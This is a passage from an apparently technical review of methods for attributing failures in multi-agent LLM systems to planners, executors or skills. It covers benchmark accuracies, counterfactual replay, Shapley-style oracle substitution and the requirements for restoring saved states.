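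The second verdict is debatable because the planner restated its requirements but kept using the same agent, which a stricter reader could call repeating a failed command. The rule relies on a language model to judge whether a change of plan was sound.

### When both are at fault

Suppose a planner needs a clinic's holiday opening hours, which appear only in a PDF notice. It can call a web agent, which cannot open PDFs, or a file agent, which can. The planner sends the web agent to the clinic's homepage four times with the same command and gets the weekday hours each time. Under the loop rule, this counts as the planner's error.

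But suppose the file agent also has a fault: it drops the last line of every page, which is where the holiday hours are. An engineer who follows the rule and repairs the planner will get another failed run, in which the planner switches to the file agent and receives the wrong hours. This time the rule makes the executor responsible. Both verdicts are reasonable, but each identifies only one of the two repairs needed. The original record could not have revealed the file agent's fault, because the file agent never ran.

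No single correction would have saved the original run, so it has no decisive step in the usual sense. An attribution method that must return one step will still return one for this run.

The definition has a different problem when either repair would have been enough. Suppose the web agent can open PDFs but overlooked the link, and the file agent works. The run could have succeeded if the planner had called the file agent or if the web agent had opened the link. The definition selects the planner's step because it came first, even though sending a capable web agent was a reasonable choice. Since planners act before executors, this tie-break tends to assign errors to planners.

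Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CHIEF looks for a single decisive cause, as Who&When does. They have not tested it on failures that build up from several small errors.

### How accurate the methods are

There are several alternatives to CHIEF. *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) describes ECHO, in which several model analysts with different instructions vote on the cause of a failure. FAMAS runs the same task many times and looks for steps that tend to accompany failure. *AgenTracer* trains a small model on failures produced by replaying runs and injecting faults, and GraphTracer trains one on graphs of how information passed between agents.

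The table gives accuracy on Who&When, as Wang and colleagues report it, when each method knows the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Model reads the whole record once | 50.0% | 5.2% | 61.1% | 13.5% |
| ECHO | 68.4% | 28.1% | 68.8% | 28.8% |
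| FAMAS | 62.1% | 41.4% | 55.6% | 23.8% |
| AgenTracer | 69.1% | 20.7% | 69.6% | 42.9% |
| GraphTracer | 74.9% | 28.6% | 76.6% | 50.0% |
| CHIEF | 77.6% | 29.3% | 76.8% | 52.0% |

CHIEF is clearly better than asking a model to read the record once. In the generated teams' runs, a single reading found the step less often than random guessing did. CHIEF leads GraphTracer by at most about three runs in any column. Its lead over ECHO may come partly from the underlying model, since CHIEF used DeepSeek-V3.2, while Banerjee and colleagues obtained ECHO's figures with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With GPT-5.2, CHIEF named the right agent in 69% of the Magentic-One runs, about the same as ECHO.

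These scores also do not measure the loop rule's effect by itself. Removing the whole last stage lowered CHIEF's agent-level accuracy on the Magentic-One runs from 77.6% to 51.7%, but that stage includes three checks besides the loop rule.

FAMAS found the right step most often in the Magentic-One runs, perhaps because its repeated runs show what happens when an agent chooses differently. It used about 432,000 tokens per failure, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF.

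ECHO's step-level accuracy on these runs rises from 28% to 42% if answers within three steps of the actual error count as correct, and to 61% if answers within five steps do. But an orchestrator's message often comes just before or after one from the agent it directs, so an answer that is one step off can mistake a selection error for a skill error, or the reverse.

### Checking the labels by restarting the agent

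These scores all measure agreement with human labels, although the decisive step is defined by what would have happened if it had been corrected. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes a typical compromise, in which a model uses the log to estimate the effect of a correction without anyone making it.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 of its failed runs. This let them estimate V(hₜ), the probability that the agent will succeed if it continues from its history h after step t. The loss at that step is

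Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

Responsibility for a failure can be divided among several steps according to how much each one lowers the chance of success. If a task starts with a 60% chance of success and three steps lower it to 50%, then 10%, then 0%, those steps account for 17%, 67% and 17% of the loss.

Four leading models read the same runs and marked 162 steps as first mistakes. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 66% of these steps, and only seven were where it fell most. Two of the models also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs, while a human annotator did so in only one of the ten. However, the chance of success also did not fall at five of the ten human-labeled steps that the researchers checked.

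This is strong evidence that labels are a poor guide to where the coding agent lost its chance of success. However, the measure compares each action with what the same agent usually does, so it can miss a habitual selection error. Suppose an orchestrator calls the web agent in 90% of runs and succeeds in 20% of those, and calls the file agent in the other 10% and succeeds in 80% of those. Its chance of success before choosing is 26%. Choosing the web agent lowers this by only six points, even though the file agent would have been 60 points better.

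Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, instead let a model replace one action in a failed run and then had the original agent continue. Because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help, they subtracted the success rate of a placebo, in which the agent repeated its original action and continued. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by an average of 51 points across 62 failures.

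This method credits a model for any repair that works, even if it differs from the annotator's. But a repair can work without correcting the original error. For example, calling the file agent at step 20 might save a run that went wrong when the orchestrator called the web agent at step 2.

Another approach is to create failures with known causes. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. The labels are reliable, but injected errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. A benchmark with one error per run also cannot test cases where a selection error and a skill error both contribute to the failure.

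A system that has to learn from unlabeled failures can also leave doubtful ones unresolved. *AECG* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a failure against a skill only if two model judges name the same skill, agree on the level at which it failed and are confident enough. The judges' agreement means little if they are similar models. In Shen and colleagues' tests, two models from the GPT-6 family marked the same step in 52 of 57 runs, while the pair of other models that agreed most often did so in only 21.

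### Replacing one component at a time

Oracle substitution measures how much each component contributes to failure across many runs, without assigning a cause to each record. In a hypothetical example, an experimenter runs the same tasks with four versions of the system, which combine either the original selector or a perfect one with either the original skills or perfect ones. A perfect selector always makes an acceptable choice, and perfect skills always do their jobs correctly when they can start.

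| | Skills as built | Perfect skills |
|---|---|---|
| **Selector as built** | 50% | 75% |
| **Perfect selector** | 70% | 90% |

Perfecting the selector first raises success by 20 points, from 50% to 70%, but perfecting it after the skills adds only 15, from 75% to 90%. Perfecting the skills adds 25 points if done first and 20 if done second. Averaging over the two orders gives 17.5 points for selection and 22.5 for skills, which add up to the full gain of 40. The remaining 10% of runs fail even with both repairs, perhaps because of coverage gaps.

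The order of the repairs affects how much improvement each one appears to make. In a hundred runs, perfect selection alone fixes 20 and perfect skills alone fix 25, but together they fix 40 instead of 45. Either repair alone would therefore fix at least five of the same runs, and those runs count toward whichever repair comes first. A repair can also add more when it comes second. In the ten-step job with 98% reliable choices and 95% reliable skills, perfect selection adds 11 points to the success rate if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, because seven jobs in a hundred need both repairs.

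The success rates don't show how many runs are of each kind. The table would look the same whether five runs could be rescued by either repair alone and none needed both, or 15 could be rescued by either alone and ten needed both. To find out, the experimenter has to give all four versions the same tasks and the same random events, then compare them run by run.

Averaging over the repair orders gives the Shapley value, which treats the components equally and makes their shares add up to the total gain, but there are other reasonable ways to divide it. An engineer who can repair only one component now should compare 20 points with 25. If better skills are already coming, repairing selection adds 15 points.

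Shah applies the same averaging to the steps of a single run. In an artificial test where a run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, the method assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45 of the responsibility and an irrelevant step about zero. Testing one step at a time would have made each of the two look either fully responsible or not responsible at all, depending on whether the other also went wrong. Shah has tested the method only on artificial examples with known causes.

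Small order effects also take many runs to detect. If the runs are independent, the experimenter would need about 2,300 of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the five-point difference between 20 and 15. A hundred runs of each would suggest that both repairs help, but would not show that their order matters.

### What has to be restored

Testing a different choice in the middle of a run requires restoring the conditions just before the original choice. The files, databases and web pages must be as they were, and the agent must see the same messages. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, add that the running programs must also be in the same state, including their random number generators.

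Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed how easily a test can miss that a saved state is incomplete. In their environment, tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored five copies of each. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once this was restored too, every copy matched the original. A test therefore has to compare at least one copy with the original run, as well as comparing the copies with one another.

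Some runs cannot be restored. Shen and colleagues exactly reconstructed only 70 of 94 recorded runs, because the others contained output that changed each time. If the agent sent an email or issued a refund, the experimenter needs a simulated version of that tool so that the test doesn't repeat the action. A hosted language model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, even at its least random setting. In that case, the experimenter has to continue from the same point many times and compare success rates instead of single outcomes.

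Another possible substitution is to replace the state an agent inherits with a correct one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in a row. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each repair started from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when it started from the code their earlier work had left. The difference measures the damage from bad handovers, which substituting a perfect selector or a perfect skill would not isolate.

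### Defining a perfect selector

The simplest perfect selector follows a reference plan written by an expert. This works poorly if several choices are acceptable, because the test would count harmless differences from the plan as errors. In FourRooms, a computer could work out every acceptable move, but an orchestrator's options have to be tested to find out which are acceptable.

One practical definition uses success rates. Let Q(h, k) be the probability of completing the task if the agent calls skill k after history h and then continues. A choice is acceptable if

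Q(h, k) ≥ maxⱼ Q(h, j) − ε

where the maximum is over all available skills j and ε is a small margin, such as five percentage points. If the file agent leads to success 80% of the time, a database agent 78% and the web agent 20%, the first two are acceptable and the web agent is not. A perfect selector may call either of the acceptable ones. It has to commit to one before the result is known, or it would get credit for predicting chance events.

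These rates are estimates, so the highest one will tend to be too high, a bias called the optimizer's curse. Suppose five skills each lead to success 50% of the time, and the experimenter tries each one eight times. The best result will average about 70%, which makes a perfect selector look 20 points better than any real selector could be. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing the skill with one set of trials and measuring its success rate with another.

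The same trials can classify an individual failure.

| Result of restarting just before the choice | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Another skill succeeds much more often than the chosen one | Selection error |
| The chosen skill usually succeeds and is about as good as any other | Execution error in the original run |
| No skill succeeds | Coverage gap, or an earlier step had already spoiled the run |

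For the first row, the later steps have to be the same in each comparison, or a weak skill later on could make a good choice look bad. The third row requires repeating the test from an earlier point. This takes a lot of computation, since testing five skills 20 times each requires 100 continuations for a single choice. Shen and colleagues used 331 per failed run, although they measured only how the original agent would do from each point, without trying the alternatives.

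Improving the skills also changes which choices are acceptable. If a perfect web agent can open PDFs, calling it for the clinic's holiday hours is no longer a selection error. If it can do the entire task alone, almost any instruction will lead to success and the selector hardly matters. The experimenter therefore has to decide what each skill is supposed to do before building its perfect version, and work out the acceptable choices again afterward.
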